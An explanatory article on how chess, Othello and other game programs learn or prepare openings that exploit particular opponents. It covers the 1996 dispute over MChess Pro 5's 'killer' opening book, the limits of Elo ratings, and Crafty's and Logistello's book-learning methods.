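# Game engines that learn each opponent's weakest openings, and what they show about learned exploitation

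## What is an opening, and what does it mean to exploit an opponent?

Exploiting an opponent means scoring more against it than sound all-round play would, by steering games toward the errors it tends to make. Programmers and researchers have pursued this in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies in real time. Much of the work concerns the opening, the first phase of a game. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a weakness ten moves in can recur in many games, unlike one in a rare endgame, which may never recur. In StarCraft, the opening is the planned order of early buildings and units.

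### Engines and opening books

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. The *FAQ* for Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, explains the basic method, minimax search. The engine tries each of its own moves, each reply to those, and so on for some number of turns. It gives the position at the end of each line a numerical score, then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always answers with the strongest reply. The starting position offers 20 moves and most later ones offer more, so a complete search becomes too slow after eight or ten turns, even at millions of positions a second. Engines therefore drop most lines early and follow a few much deeper. This procedure doesn't consider who the opponent is. The engine judges the "strongest reply" by its own scoring, whether or not this opponent would find it.

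An opening book is a stored set of opening positions with the moves the program may play in each, which it uses instead of searching. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Opening Book* page gives three reasons for having one. Looking up a move saves time, the stored moves draw on a large literature and are often better than what a search would find, and choosing randomly among them gives variety, which search alone hardly does. Once the opponent plays something the book lacks, the program is "out of book" and has to search. Levene and Bar-Ilan recount in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* that in 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that later beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, lost to the program Fritz 3 after making a crucial mistake just as it left its book.

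People fill opening books by hand or from collections of games. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, spent an hour a day for almost three years typing in lines from an encyclopedia of openings, about 300,000 moves, and Belle became much stronger as a result. Deep Blue had a small hand-made book of about 4,000 positions, which it extended with statistics from past games. A commercial book from 2005 held about 20 million positions from a million human games. Each entry can record how often the position arose, who won, and how the program itself has done from it. A programmer can also add a killer line, prepared because a particular rival program makes mistakes in it.

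### Why the same loss can happen twice

Suppose one program beats another and then repeats its own moves in the next game. If the loser follows the same line from its opening book and then, given the same time on the clock, computes the same replies, it loses the same game again. The chess programmer Amir Ban (1998), in *What to do against a learner*, argued that the programs of his day could be beaten this way because they played more or less deterministically once out of book. A line can be exploited if it leads a particular program, playing as it always does, to a loss, even if the line contains no bad move in the ordinary sense.

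Human players had already found ways to exploit an engine's openings. Hyatt (1999) reported that his engine Crafty played over 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers, where people looked for a weak book line that it followed repeatedly. They played that line until they found a win, then replayed the winning game many times. They could do this without being better at chess than Crafty, because they needed only one win and an opponent that would play the same moves again. Hyatt at first removed such lines from the book by hand and later automated their removal.

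Ban's own, simpler remedy was to vary the program's play. A programmer can slightly randomize some of the evaluation weights before each move, or let the program sometimes choose its second-best move when that is almost as good. This defeats an opponent that merely repeats a win. Ban conceded that it would do little against an opponent that had found a real weakness, such as poor endgame play, and could exploit it, though he thought computers were a long way from doing that.

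Engines have become far stronger since, but they still repeat openings. The Top Chess Engine Championship's *Openings FAQ* reports a 100-game test between leading engines in which 88% of the games fell into just five of the codes that chess players use to classify openings. The championship therefore assigns the starting positions, rather than letting engines choose their own openings, and has the competitors play each position from both sides.

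### Strength as a single number

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, one number per player, from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If A and B stand for the two ratings, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

If a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The conversion table in FIDE's *Rating Regulations* (2023), which govern international chess, gives the same figure. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. FIDE sets the constant at 10 for players who have reached 2400, so such a player with this 200-point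 advantage gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss.

The formula also converts small rating advantages into expected scores. In *Value of a really good book*, on a computer-chess forum, Corbit relayed a test result in which a good opening book added about 35 points to Stockfish's rating. If this second-hand figure is right, the book would raise Stockfish's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 55%.

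Ratings have a limit that matters a good deal here. They summarize results against a pool of opponents, and the Stockfish developers warn that a different pool, or a different book in the test games, gives a different number. Imagine a program that has two openings to choose from and meets two opponents, X and Y, equally often. The scores are invented:

| | Score against X | Score against Y | Average |
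|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Opening 2 | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |

A program that must use one opening against everybody should use opening 1. If the opponent is known to be X, it should use opening 2, which scores 25 percentage points more. By FIDE's table, a score of 55% corresponds to a lead of 36 rating points and a score of 80% to a lead of 240, so switching to opening 2 against X looks like about 200 points of added strength. Against Y, opening 2 makes the program look 193 points weaker than its opponent. The program's general strength is the same throughout, and the gain comes from matching the opening to the opponent, which requires knowing who the opponent is. With these figures, opening 2 is the better choice only if the chance of facing X is above six in eleven, or about 55%.

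### Rock-paper-scissors

Exact definitions are easier to give in rock-paper-scissors than in chess, where nobody can compute perfect play. The winner of each game takes 1 from the loser, and neither player gains or loses anything in a tie. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The cells below show what each choice earns from each part of that mixture.

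| Choice | From rock (50%) | From paper (25%) | From scissors (25%) | Total per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The 50/25/25 prediction is an opponent model, which is a description of what a given opponent will do, usually as a probability for each move or plan. Always playing paper is the best response to it, meaning the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opposing strategy.

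Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is the equilibrium strategy, and it earns exactly 0 on average against every opponent, including this one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game (the average result that each side can guarantee itself, here 0) whatever the opponent does. Exploitation means using an opponent's particular errors to score more than an equilibrium strategy would, as always playing paper does against the rock-lover, earning an average of 0.25 a game.

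Always playing paper is also easy to beat, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 every game, four times what the exploiter was earning. Exploitability measures this danger. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) define it as the payoff above the equilibrium value that an opponent can get by playing a best response. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the rock-lover's mixture 0.25, and equal mixing 0. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds that against a fixed, flawed opponent, equilibrium play gives up as much as the whole gain that a best response would have made.

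*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports matches of 1,000 throws among 43 programs, most of them entries in two old programming competitions and some of them deliberately weak. A player that chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability averages 0 against these programs. The best program, Greenberg, tracks many predictions of the opponent at once and follows whichever has worked. It averaged 288 points a match, and its worst result against any program was a loss of about 4. Perfectly safe play can therefore miss most of the points available against weak opponents.

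A player can also have a high average and still lose badly to one opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 27 billion parameters that predicted the opponent's next throw and countered it. The model averaged 193 points a match against the same field but lost 67 points a match to one program in it.

Caen and colleagues found a similar result in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards. They trained a neural network to move from equilibrium play toward a best response as it gathered more data on its opponent's play. Against an opponent that raised far too often, the equilibrium strategy won 0.018 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand and the network won 0.839. The network did worse than equilibrium play against some milder opponents, an early sign of the trade-off between gain and risk.

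### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. This pattern is called non-transitivity, and it can occur between whole players or programs as well as single moves. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call a game fully transitive if, whenever player A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A also beats C more than half the time. They place real games on a spectrum, with chess and Go mostly transitive and StarCraft II containing cycles. Tavares (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, also found programs for the original StarCraft that beat one another in a circle. Even complicated games with many players don't always produce cycles. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight AI models played Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, and their pairwise results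 ranked them in order with no cycles.

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when a game departs from the Elo model in this way, the long-run ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 75% of games. If all three pairs meet equally often, the players' ratings come out equal and wrongly predict 50% for every pairing. If A and C never meet, A settles about 191 points above B, and B 191 above C. The ratings then predict that A will score 90% against C, when the true figure is 25%. If A and B are the pair that never meets, B comes top and A last.

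Even without a cycle, ratings can mislead, because a player who crushes one weak opponent can be rated above a player who beats everyone narrowly. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, one player narrowly beats both of the others, while a second loses narrowly to the first and crushes the third. If a narrow favorite scores 55% on average and a crushing one 95%, then from one game against each rival the first player expects 1.10 points and the second 1.40. The second player therefore gets the higher rating, despite being more likely to lose when the two meet.

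### Three routes to exploitation

Programs have exploited opponents by learning from game results, by computing responses to a model of the opponent, and by training against a copy of them.

Learning from results requires the least knowledge. The program records how its games went and shifts toward the openings that scored well. In chess this is called book learning, and it means changing the moves in an opening book, or how often the program chooses them, based on how games went. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Book Learning* page, the program can learn from the final result or from its own evaluations in the first few searches after it leaves the book. It finds out only how the opening it chose turned out, not how the others would have done. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. The program has to play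 games to find out which openings work, and it will lose some of them.

Computing against an opponent model can work before the first game if someone has a good prediction of what the opponent will do. The program either calculates a best response, as in the table for the rock-lover, or searches as usual but assumes the opponent will play the predicted reply instead of the strongest one. If the prediction is wrong, the program may allow a strong reply that an ordinary search would have found.

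The last method requires a copy of the opponent that can be played at will. Strong programs often learn by self-play, meaning they play against themselves or their earlier versions. In this method, a new player trains against only one fixed program and keeps whatever beats it. The result is an adversarial policy, which may play badly against anyone else. Lanctot and colleagues did this on a small scale, training eight learners separately against each of their rock-paper-scissors programs, in some cases over millions of matches. Against the average program, the best existing rival won 316 points a match and the best trained learner won 420.

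## What happened when a chess program's openings were aimed at its rivals?

Because every copy of a commercial chess program played the same way, a programmer in the 1990s could buy a rival program, run it on a second computer for game after game, and see where it went wrong. In October 1996, programmers and customers argued on an internet newsgroup about whether the makers of the program MChess Pro 5 had prepared its opening book this way, and how much of its high rating came from that.

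The rating came from the SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose volunteers played commercial programs against each other and published a list that many buyers consulted. Matches were normally 20 games, ten with each color, and each program used its own opening book. On the September 1996 list, Genius 3 was first with 2420 points, MChess Pro 5 second with 2418, Rebel 6 third with 2415 and Hiarcs 3 ninth with 2380. By these ratings, MChess should have scored about 50% against Genius and Rebel, and about 55% against Hiarcs.

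### The accusation and the answers

Schröder (1996) reported in *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* that MChess had beaten Genius 3 by 7.5–2.5, Rebel 6 by 13–1 and Hiarcs 3 by 19–0. The matches used two identical machines and allowed two hours for 40 moves. He called such scores impossible without traps in the opening book. Schröder had a commercial interest in the matter, since he had written Rebel and competed with MChess for customers.

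He also said that MChess's book editor, Sandro Necchi, had explained to Rebel's book editor at a 1994 tournament how he made the traps. Necchi would choose an opening and watch a rival such as Genius play it. When the rival made a mistake, Necchi stored the winning continuation in MChess's book. MChess could then repeat the win against any copy of Genius that repeated the mistake.

Necchi and Marty Hirsch, who wrote MChess, replied three days later. "We DO NOT hunt for mistakes by other programs," Hirsch wrote. He said the book held only lines they believed to be objectively strong. Necchi disputed Schröder's version of the 1994 conversation, said he prepared more with human opponents in mind, and declined to reveal his real method. Both added that other teams, including Rebel's, also prepared against rival programs. They were at least partly right about this, because Schröder admitted telling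 his editor to put two or three lines aimed at MChess into Rebel 8. He described them as a suggestion that MChess's makers stop.

### A win stored in advance

One of the games against Genius illustrates the dispute. MChess, playing White, opened with the Urusov Gambit (1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nf6 3.d4 exd4 4.Nf3), which gives up a pawn for fast development.

Genius took a second pawn with its knight, White's queen took one back on d4, and the knight returned to f6. On moves 6 to 10 White played Bg5, Nc3, queenside castling, Qh4 and Rhe1, and Genius answered with Be7, c6, d5, Be6 and h6. On move 11 White played Bd3 and Genius castled kingside.

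Black's tenth move attacks the bishop on g5 with the h-pawn, but capturing would open the file between White's queen on h4 and the rook on h8, and White would take the rook. White therefore leaves the bishop where it is and aims the other bishop at h7. Genius castles on move 11, which gets the rook out of danger and makes the threat to the bishop real, but also puts the king where White's pieces are pointed.

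White replied 12.Bxh6, regaining the pawn and breaking into the king's shelter. Schröder considered Black lost from there.

Genius moved its knight to e4, which uncovered an attack on White's queen, and then chased the queen to h5, e5 and f4. On move 15 the knight took White's knight on c3. White ignored the capture, gave up a rook for the bishop on e6, and attacked the king with 17.Qg4 g5 18.Nxg5 Kh8.

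MChess played its first 18 moves from its opening book. Its first search, at move 19, found a forced mate in nine, and the game ended in mate on move 27.

So the book held White's answers to seven Black moves in a row, the first of which was castling, a move that Schröder thought no human player rated even 1500 would make there. It is hard to see why anyone would store those answers for use against people. But Schröder also wrote that Rebel 6 and Hiarcs 3 castled in the same position and lost. A line that beats every program of its day exploits a weakness they share, in this case poor judgment of king safety, and its author need not have studied Genius in particular.

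A customer's experience also fits badly with Hirsch's description of the book as a help to people building their own repertoire. Albert Silver tried to learn openings from the book of an earlier version, MChess Pro 3.5, but gave up. When he followed the lines to their ends, one side usually already had a lost position, and he couldn't expect human opponents to follow them too.

### What the matches show

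For every game, Schröder recorded the move at which MChess left its book and how the program evaluated its first move after that. Evaluations are in pawns. An advantage of three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, is normally enough to win.

| Opponent | MChess's score | Games with an exit evaluation of +2.20 or more, or forced mate | Different pairs of exit move and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
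| Genius 3 | 7.5–2.5 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Rebel 6 | 13–1 | 6 of 14 | 9 |
| Hiarcs 3 | 19–0 | 17 of 19 | 9 |

The evaluations support Schröder's charge that MChess was winning because of its opening book. In 30 of the 43 games, MChess was at least 2.20 pawns ahead or had a forced mate before it had calculated a move, and it scored 29.5 points from those games. Against Hiarcs, its advantage on leaving the book reached 14.32 pawns, and in five games against Rebel it left the book at move 19 with a forced mate in eight. In the three games where Genius left the opening less than a pawn down, MChess drew two and lost one. But MChess did well against Rebel even from modest advantages, so the book may not fully explain that result.

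Many of the wins in MChess's 19–0 result were near-repeats of one another. Six games left the book at move 35 with an evaluation of +7.33, and four more at move 25 with +8.53. The 19 wins had only nine different combinations of exit move and evaluation. Schröder counted just two different games after removing what he called doubles, which suggests he used a looser test of what makes two games the same. MChess also had White in all 19. The match shows that Hiarcs 3 would repeatedly enter a few lost positions. It can't show how much stronger MChess was in general, because repeated losses to the same trap add little new information.

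The SSDF's own matches are a better test because Schröder didn't play them and each side had White ten times. MChess also beat Hiarcs 3 in these, by 16.5–3.5. Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs and so was also a competitor, pointed out that MChess then lost 13.5–6.5 to Hiarcs 4, which had a larger and quite different book. Taken at face value, the two results put Hiarcs 4 almost 400 rating points above Hiarcs 3, but the SSDF list had them 12 points apart.

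The same comparison works for all three rivals. The older versions were MChess's main competition when it came out, and the newer ones had almost exactly the same average rating:

| Opponents | Average rating | MChess's score in SSDF matches |
|---|---|---|
| Genius 3, Rebel 6, Hiarcs 3 | 2405 | 45.5 of 60 |
| Genius 4, Rebel 7, Hiarcs 4 | 2404 | 25 of 60 |

MChess scored 76% against the first group and 42% against the second. Some games were repeats, so each score reflects fewer than 60 independent trials, but a gap of 34 percentage points between equally strong groups is hard to explain unless something in MChess's play fitted the older versions. Its advantage was specific to particular versions of particular programs and mostly disappeared when those programs changed. The results don't show whether Necchi searched for their mistakes or found the lines some other way.

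### How many rating points was it worth?

Before the matches, Hirsch wrote that preparing openings against commercial rivals mattered "somewhat", but less than people might expect, because an SSDF rating was based on hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder estimated the effect at 100 points or more.

Some arithmetic shows what each claim requires. Turned around, the Elo formula says that a score of s (as a fraction of the points available) against equally rated opponents corresponds to a lead of

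400 × log10(s / (1 − s)).

Suppose a program meets 20 opponents of its own strength equally often and scores 50% against each. Its programmer then prepares opening lines that raise the score to 90% against three of them. The average score rises to (3 × 90% + 17 × 50%) / 20, or 56%, and the formula gives a rating gain of 400 × log10(0.56/0.44), or about 42 points. Each additional opponent targeted this way adds two percentage points to the average score.

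| Opponents caught, out of 20 | Average score | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 14 |
| 3 | 56% | 42 |
| 7 | 64% | 100 |
| 20 | 90% | 382 |

To gain Schröder's 100 points, MChess would thus have to score 90% against about seven of 20 opponents. Hirsch was right that a large pool of opponents dilutes the effect, but scoring that well against three of them would still help considerably.

Göran Grottling, who had started the Swedish list, recalculated it without 170 of MChess's 699 games, those against the versions of Genius, Rebel and Hiarcs that critics said its openings targeted. MChess's rating fell 32 points, from 2418 to 2386. The formula gives a similar drop of about 34 points. With all its games included, MChess had scored 65% against opponents averaging 2313, which works out to about 2421. Without the disputed games, it had scored 62% against opponents averaging 2302, or about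 2387.

Schröder replied that 32 was too low because the stored lines worked against programs that Grottling had left in. He may be right about some of those programs, but the remaining results don't suggest there were many. For instance, MChess lost 14–6 to both Nimzo 3 and WChess on the same type of machine. Thirty-two points is the best estimate available, and it is much closer to Hirsch's "somewhat" than to Schröder's 100.

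Grottling thought 32 points was not much, since it was almost within MChess's margin of error of about 28 points either way. He conceded that second place looks much better than ninth, where MChess landed. The top nine programs were within 40 points of each other, so a small gain in rating could move a program ahead of most of the others. For a customer choosing from the top of the list, Schröder had a point, even though his number was too high.

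Grottling said that some programmers had been adding killer lines against their main competitors for more than ten years, since before MChess. One machine from the American maker Fidelity had several such lines against a rival's model, and after more than 500 games he found that they had changed its rating by only 5 to 10 points. This is consistent with the table's figure of 14 for a single victim.

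Later games did little to change the order. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) rates MChess Pro 5 and Rebel 6 at 2308, Genius 3 at 2313 and Hiarcs 3 at 2275. All four ratings are 105 to 110 points lower than in 1996, so the gaps between them have hardly changed. MChess had played only 70 more games on that hardware in the meantime.

### How the tests changed

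Schröder was angriest that the targeted programs couldn't adapt. The SSDF tested new programs against old ones, and Rebel 6 or Hiarcs 3, once sold, would keep playing from the same book. Chris Whittington, who was developing Chess System Tal, recommended book learning, so that a program would abandon a line after losing with it. This could help future programs but not those already on the SSDF's list.

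Schröder suggested that the SSDF stop counting duplicate games, so that a program could win only once with a stored line. Grottling objected that a program's losses repeat too. If half the games in a 12–8 match were duplicates, he said, removing them would leave 6–4 and the same percentage. Schröder's own tables support this. When games with the same exit move and evaluation are counted only once, MChess's total over the three matches falls from 39.5 points in 43 games to 22.5 in 26, but its score drops only from 92% to 87%. The rule would also have been easy to evade. Another contributor, Urban Koistinen, noted that a program could add a little randomness once it was winning, so that each repeat would count as a new game.

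Several contributors wanted to take the choice of opening away from the programs. Alexander Fuchs proposed switching off opening books and using a large, secret set of positions from seven to ten moves into the game, each played twice so that both programs had both sides. Herbert Pohlai proposed letting the programs use their books as usual, then starting a second game, with colors reversed, from the position reached once both programs were out of book. A program that had steered its rival into a lost position would then have to defend that position itself.

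Both schemes have drawbacks. If a starting position is already lost for one side, each program wins once, and the pair of games doesn't show which is better. This matters little when the programs are equally strong, but a program that would normally take 75% of the points gets one point from the pair instead of one and a half. Bad starting positions therefore make strong programs look weaker and weak ones stronger. The choice of positions can also favor a program that happens to play them well. A ban on books excludes honest work as well as traps. One contributor mentioned that Nimzo's book editor had spent two years on a book that contained no lines aimed at rivals.

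Testers have mostly accepted those drawbacks. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rank engines by their games against each other, prohibit specialized engine books and start games from a common book no more than 12 moves deep, according to *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022). The Top Chess Engine Championship also assigns openings. Under such rules, an engine cannot use a killer line or anything it has learned about which openings to choose.

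At least until 2021, the SSDF still let engines bring their own opening books. In a forum thread that year, *is there a tool to generate killer or drawing books?*, Blass described how to automate the work that Schröder had accused Necchi of doing by hand. Stockfish plays White against some engine X, and if it doesn't lose, its moves go into a book. In the next game it follows the book until X plays something new, then calculates its own moves and stores those too if the result is good. X's play varies only so much, so after enough games the book should cover nearly all of it. Blass saw a competitive use for this only on lists like the SSDF's. Another member replied that most engine matches forbid engines from bringing their own books for exactly this reason.

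A third member tried a version of the idea by having Stockfish 13 play itself at a tenth of a second per move and rebuilding Black's opening book after every game. At the time of writing, the book had given Black no advantage. This was a hard test because White was as strong as Black and made few mistakes worth storing.

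## How does an engine learn from its own games which openings to play?

Robert Hyatt added book learning to his engine Crafty because people on chess servers kept finding a weak line in its opening book and replaying the win. Randomness alone would not have solved this. Hyatt (2002) explained in a forum reply that a book random enough to vary the play will include some bad moves, and that a program that can't discard them may be worse off than with no book.

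Crafty therefore changes its book as it plays. Its manual describes four figures for each book move: how often it occurs in the games used to build the book, its ratio of wins to losses, Crafty's evaluation of the position, and a learned value from Crafty's own games. Crafty combines these into one score, drops moves that have never won, keeps the best few and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. Hyatt usually had it keep five moves, but only three against titled players and two against computers. Crafty puts a move with a very high learned value ahead of the others and excludes any move with a very low one.

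### Learning from losses

When Crafty is checkmated or resigns, it goes back along its book line to the last position where it had a choice of moves. It marks the move it chose there "never play again".

Suppose the book gave Crafty two moves to choose from at move 7 and two more at move 9. After a loss, Crafty bans the move it played at move 9. If the opponent steers the next game into the same position and the other move loses too, Crafty had no alternative left at move 9, so it bans the move it played at move 7. Repeated losses remove the line from the end toward the beginning.

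This method is for positions that Crafty evaluates as acceptable but plays badly. It is crude because one loss is enough to rule out a move, even if the real mistake came 40 moves later. Ban noted that the move a learning program changes is usually not the one that lost the game, and probably not a bad move. This hardly matters against an opponent who is replaying a win, since any change breaks the replay, but each change may remove a good move from the book.

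Credit assignment is the problem of working out which moves deserve credit for a win or blame for a loss. Crafty's other method handles it more carefully.

### Learning from the first ten evaluations

Crafty can also evaluate an opening before the game ends. It stores the evaluations from its first ten searches after leaving its opening book, then updates the learned values of the moves that led there. In version 19.15, the code in *learn.c* does this in four steps.

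Crafty first reduces the ten evaluations to one. It takes the highest and the lowest and uses whichever came later, since that shows whether the position was improving or getting worse. This helps with gambits, because a program that has accepted a pawn may start out ahead, and its evaluations may show only gradually that taking the pawn was a mistake. The code also has a rule for averaging the ten evaluations when neither the highest nor the lowest came later, but as written that rule is never used.

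Next Crafty multiplies this evaluation by the depth of the search, since deeper searches are more reliable, and by a factor that depends on the two players' ratings. With a search 12 half-moves deep, the results are:

| Opponent | Crafty 0.80 pawns behind | Crafty 0.80 pawns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points stronger | −0.48 | +0.96 |
| Equal | −0.96 | +0.24 |
| 400 points weaker | −1.92 | +0.05 |

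Against an equal opponent, a bad evaluation counts four times as much as a good one. Against a weaker opponent, a good evaluation counts for almost nothing, because Crafty would probably have got ahead with a poor opening too. Falling behind against a weaker opponent is much stronger evidence that the opening is poor. The simpler rule in Hyatt's manual, written for an earlier version, was to take any score against a weaker opponent "with a grain of salt".

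The third step assigns each book move a share of the blame. Suppose Crafty has White against an equal opponent and leaves the book 0.30 pawns ahead, but its evaluation then falls to −0.80. The table gives an adjustment of −0.96. If the book offered a choice at four positions along the line, the moves played at the first three receive −0.24, −0.48 and −0.72, and the move played at the last receives the full −0.96. AI Factory (2007), a games developer, recommended the same approach, with heavy adjustments deep in the line and slight ones near the start. An early move leads to many different positions, so one bad game is weak evidence against it.

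Finally, Crafty averages each adjustment with the move's existing learned value. If the last move had a value of +0.20, its new value is (0.20 − 0.96)/2, or −0.38. A move with no learned value takes the adjustment as its value.

With this averaging, the latest game accounts for half of the learned value and the last three games for seven-eighths. Crafty can therefore quickly drop a line that starts going wrong, but it never builds up a long-run average.

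Neither method helps much if an opponent leaves the book after a few moves and then replays the same game with improvements until it wins. Crafty uses position learning for this case. If its evaluation drops by about a third of a pawn between one search and the next, soon after the book ends, it saves the position and the new evaluation to disk for later searches to use. The manual gives an example in which Crafty moved a knight to a square where it became trapped, and only detected the loss two moves later. In the next game, a search that reached the stored position would reveal the problem in time to avoid it, or at least several moves earlier.

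### Adding moves and searching for improvements

Marty Hirsch's MChess, the program accused of using killer lines, also learned from its own games, but it both added and deleted book moves. In a 2001 paper quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, Hirsch explained that MChess deleted a move if the evaluation just after the game left the book was not too high and later got worse. It added moves if the evaluation started out not too low, rose fairly steadily, and was satisfactory later in the game. If the rise wasn't steady enough, Hirsch preferred to wait, since better moves might appear in a future game.

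Michael Buro's Logistello, a program for the board game Othello, went further by looking for the best place to change a losing line. *LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002) describes a book of about 23,000 games that also contains evaluations of the best alternatives to the moves played. The program arranges the games as a tree, with the result of a game at the end of each branch. At every position, it evaluates the untried moves and adds the best one to the tree.

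Suppose Logistello loses a game by 10 discs, and its best untried alternatives were these (the figures are invented):

| Alternative at | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Move 5 | Loss by 2 |
| Move 8 | Loss by 6 |
| Move 11 | Loss by 4 |

Logistello works backward from the end of the game, choosing the best available result at each of its own turns. The alternative at move 11 would reduce the loss from 10 to 4. The one at move 8 is no improvement, but the one at move 5 would reduce the loss to 2, so Logistello plays that one next time. Crafty's method of learning from losses would have changed move 11 instead. If the new move 5 loses by 8, Logistello can return to the old line and try the alternative at move 11.

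On the opponent's turns, Buro's method assumes the reply that is worst for the program, even if no opponent has ever played it. The method is therefore good at repairing an opening book but isn't designed to exploit anyone. It will reject a line that beats every actual opponent if it finds a refutation that they have all missed.

Simple counts of results have the opposite weakness, because they can keep rewarding a move after opponents have learned how to answer it. H. G. Muller described such a case in a forum discussion of Polyglot, a tool that supplies engines with book moves. Suppose players answered an opening move 1,000 times with reply A, which scored 40%, before someone discovered reply B, which scored 60% in 100 games. Polyglot weights replies by the points they have earned, so A outweighs B by 400 to 60. The opening move still looks good, with a score of 58% over the 1,100 games,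 but if good players now choose B nine times in ten, its true score is about 42%.

Working backward through the tree corrects this, but only if the tree contains the right moves. A programmer of the engine Komodo pointed out in the same discussion that a book may include two poor moves but omit a better one, which makes the position look worse than it is. He suggested having the engine search every book position and add its own choice, much as Buro had done. The evaluations can also become outdated when the program changes. In April 1997, Buro recomputed Logistello's whole book with a new evaluation function.

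### One record for everyone, or one for each opponent?

Crafty's book stores a single learned value for each move, which combines games against all opponents. It does this even though Crafty receives the opponent's name on a server and includes the players' names in its log of learned lines. Hyatt invited users to send him their logs, which he would merge and distribute so that every copy could learn from the others' games.

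That works well for finding lines that are bad against everyone, but badly for finding lines that are good against one opponent. Pollock (2004), in *Book Learning in the aggregate or by engine v engine?*, described an engine that regularly beats B with a certain opening and regularly loses to C with it. If the engine keeps one record for all opponents, the wins and losses cancel out and it learns nothing. Pollock also warned against letting two engines learn in the same book file while they play each other, since every win for one is a loss for the other. He complained that he couldn't tell which kind of record an engine kept, because its author didn't say.

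In the earlier invented example of two openings played against X and Y, keeping a separate record for each opponent would raise the program's average score from 55% to 67.5%. With a combined record, the program should settle on opening 1, which had the better average. With separate records, it would play opening 2 against X, where it scores 80%, and opening 1 against Y.

Hirsch wrote that some programs only lowered the probability of unsuccessful moves and never added new ones. This narrows the book over time, which may help against one opponent "at the expense of the results against other opponents". The method he described is still in commercial use. According to ChessBase's *Fritz Help*, the program changes the weights of its book moves based on the results of its own games. A program that plays a long series against one rival can end up with a book fitted to that rival without storing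 the rival's name, and take the same book into its next match.

Separate records avoid this, but each contains much less evidence. Crafty's 20,000 games a year were spread over all the people and programs it met on the servers, so a record for one opponent might contain a few dozen games, divided among several openings. The record would also become less useful if the opponent changed its book, as Hiarcs did between versions 3 and 4.

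### How many games does it take?

Suppose a program scores 50% in the long run with one opening and 40% with another, a gap worth about 70 rating points. After ten games with each, the worse opening will have the higher score about 25% of the time and the same score another 16%.

To find out how many games would be enough, it is necessary to choose how often to be wrong. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. If there are no draws, the number of games needed with each opening is about

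(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)².

This comes to about 385 games with each opening, or 388 with a slightly more exact formula. Draws make scores less variable, so if half the games are drawn, about 190 with each opening are enough. Smaller differences need many more games. Telling 50% from 45% without draws takes about 1,560 with each opening.

Few programs play that many games against one opponent. Crafty's methods can still work because they mostly deal with an easier problem. The calculation assumes independent games, whereas a person replaying a win plays the same game each time. One loss may be enough to show that the line needs changing, without knowing whether it would score 40% or 50% in general. Evaluations taken soon after the book ends are probably also a better measure of the opening than the final result, since they leave out the luck of the rest of the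 game.

The evidence for choosing among ordinary openings is much less encouraging. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish 15.1 play itself at three reduced strengths. They tested ten first moves for White and ten replies to 1.e4 for Black, with 290 games per opening at each strength, or 17,400 in all.

White's most successful first move was 1.e4 at the lowest level, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest. But statistical tests found no reliable sign that the openings' relative merits changed with playing strength, and two of the leads across both colors were only a single game. With 290 games, the uncertainty around one opening's win rate spanned about 11 percentage points. Even if all ten openings were equally good, chance would typically put about nine points between the best and worst results.

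The researchers then simulated ten openings whose true win rates varied with a standard deviation of three points, near the top of their estimates for White's moves. After 290 games with each opening, the one with the best results had the highest true win rate in about 44% of simulations. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000 games with each opening. A shortlist was easier to find, since the best opening was among the top three 78% of the time after 290 games.

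A follow-up with new games also weakened one of the study's own findings. White's worst move, 1.d3, had originally won 40.0% of its games, compared with 46.9% for the other nine moves. In the new games, the figures were 37.4% and 40.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When a program picks the best or worst of many results, its choice partly reflects luck, so the difference tends to shrink when it plays again.

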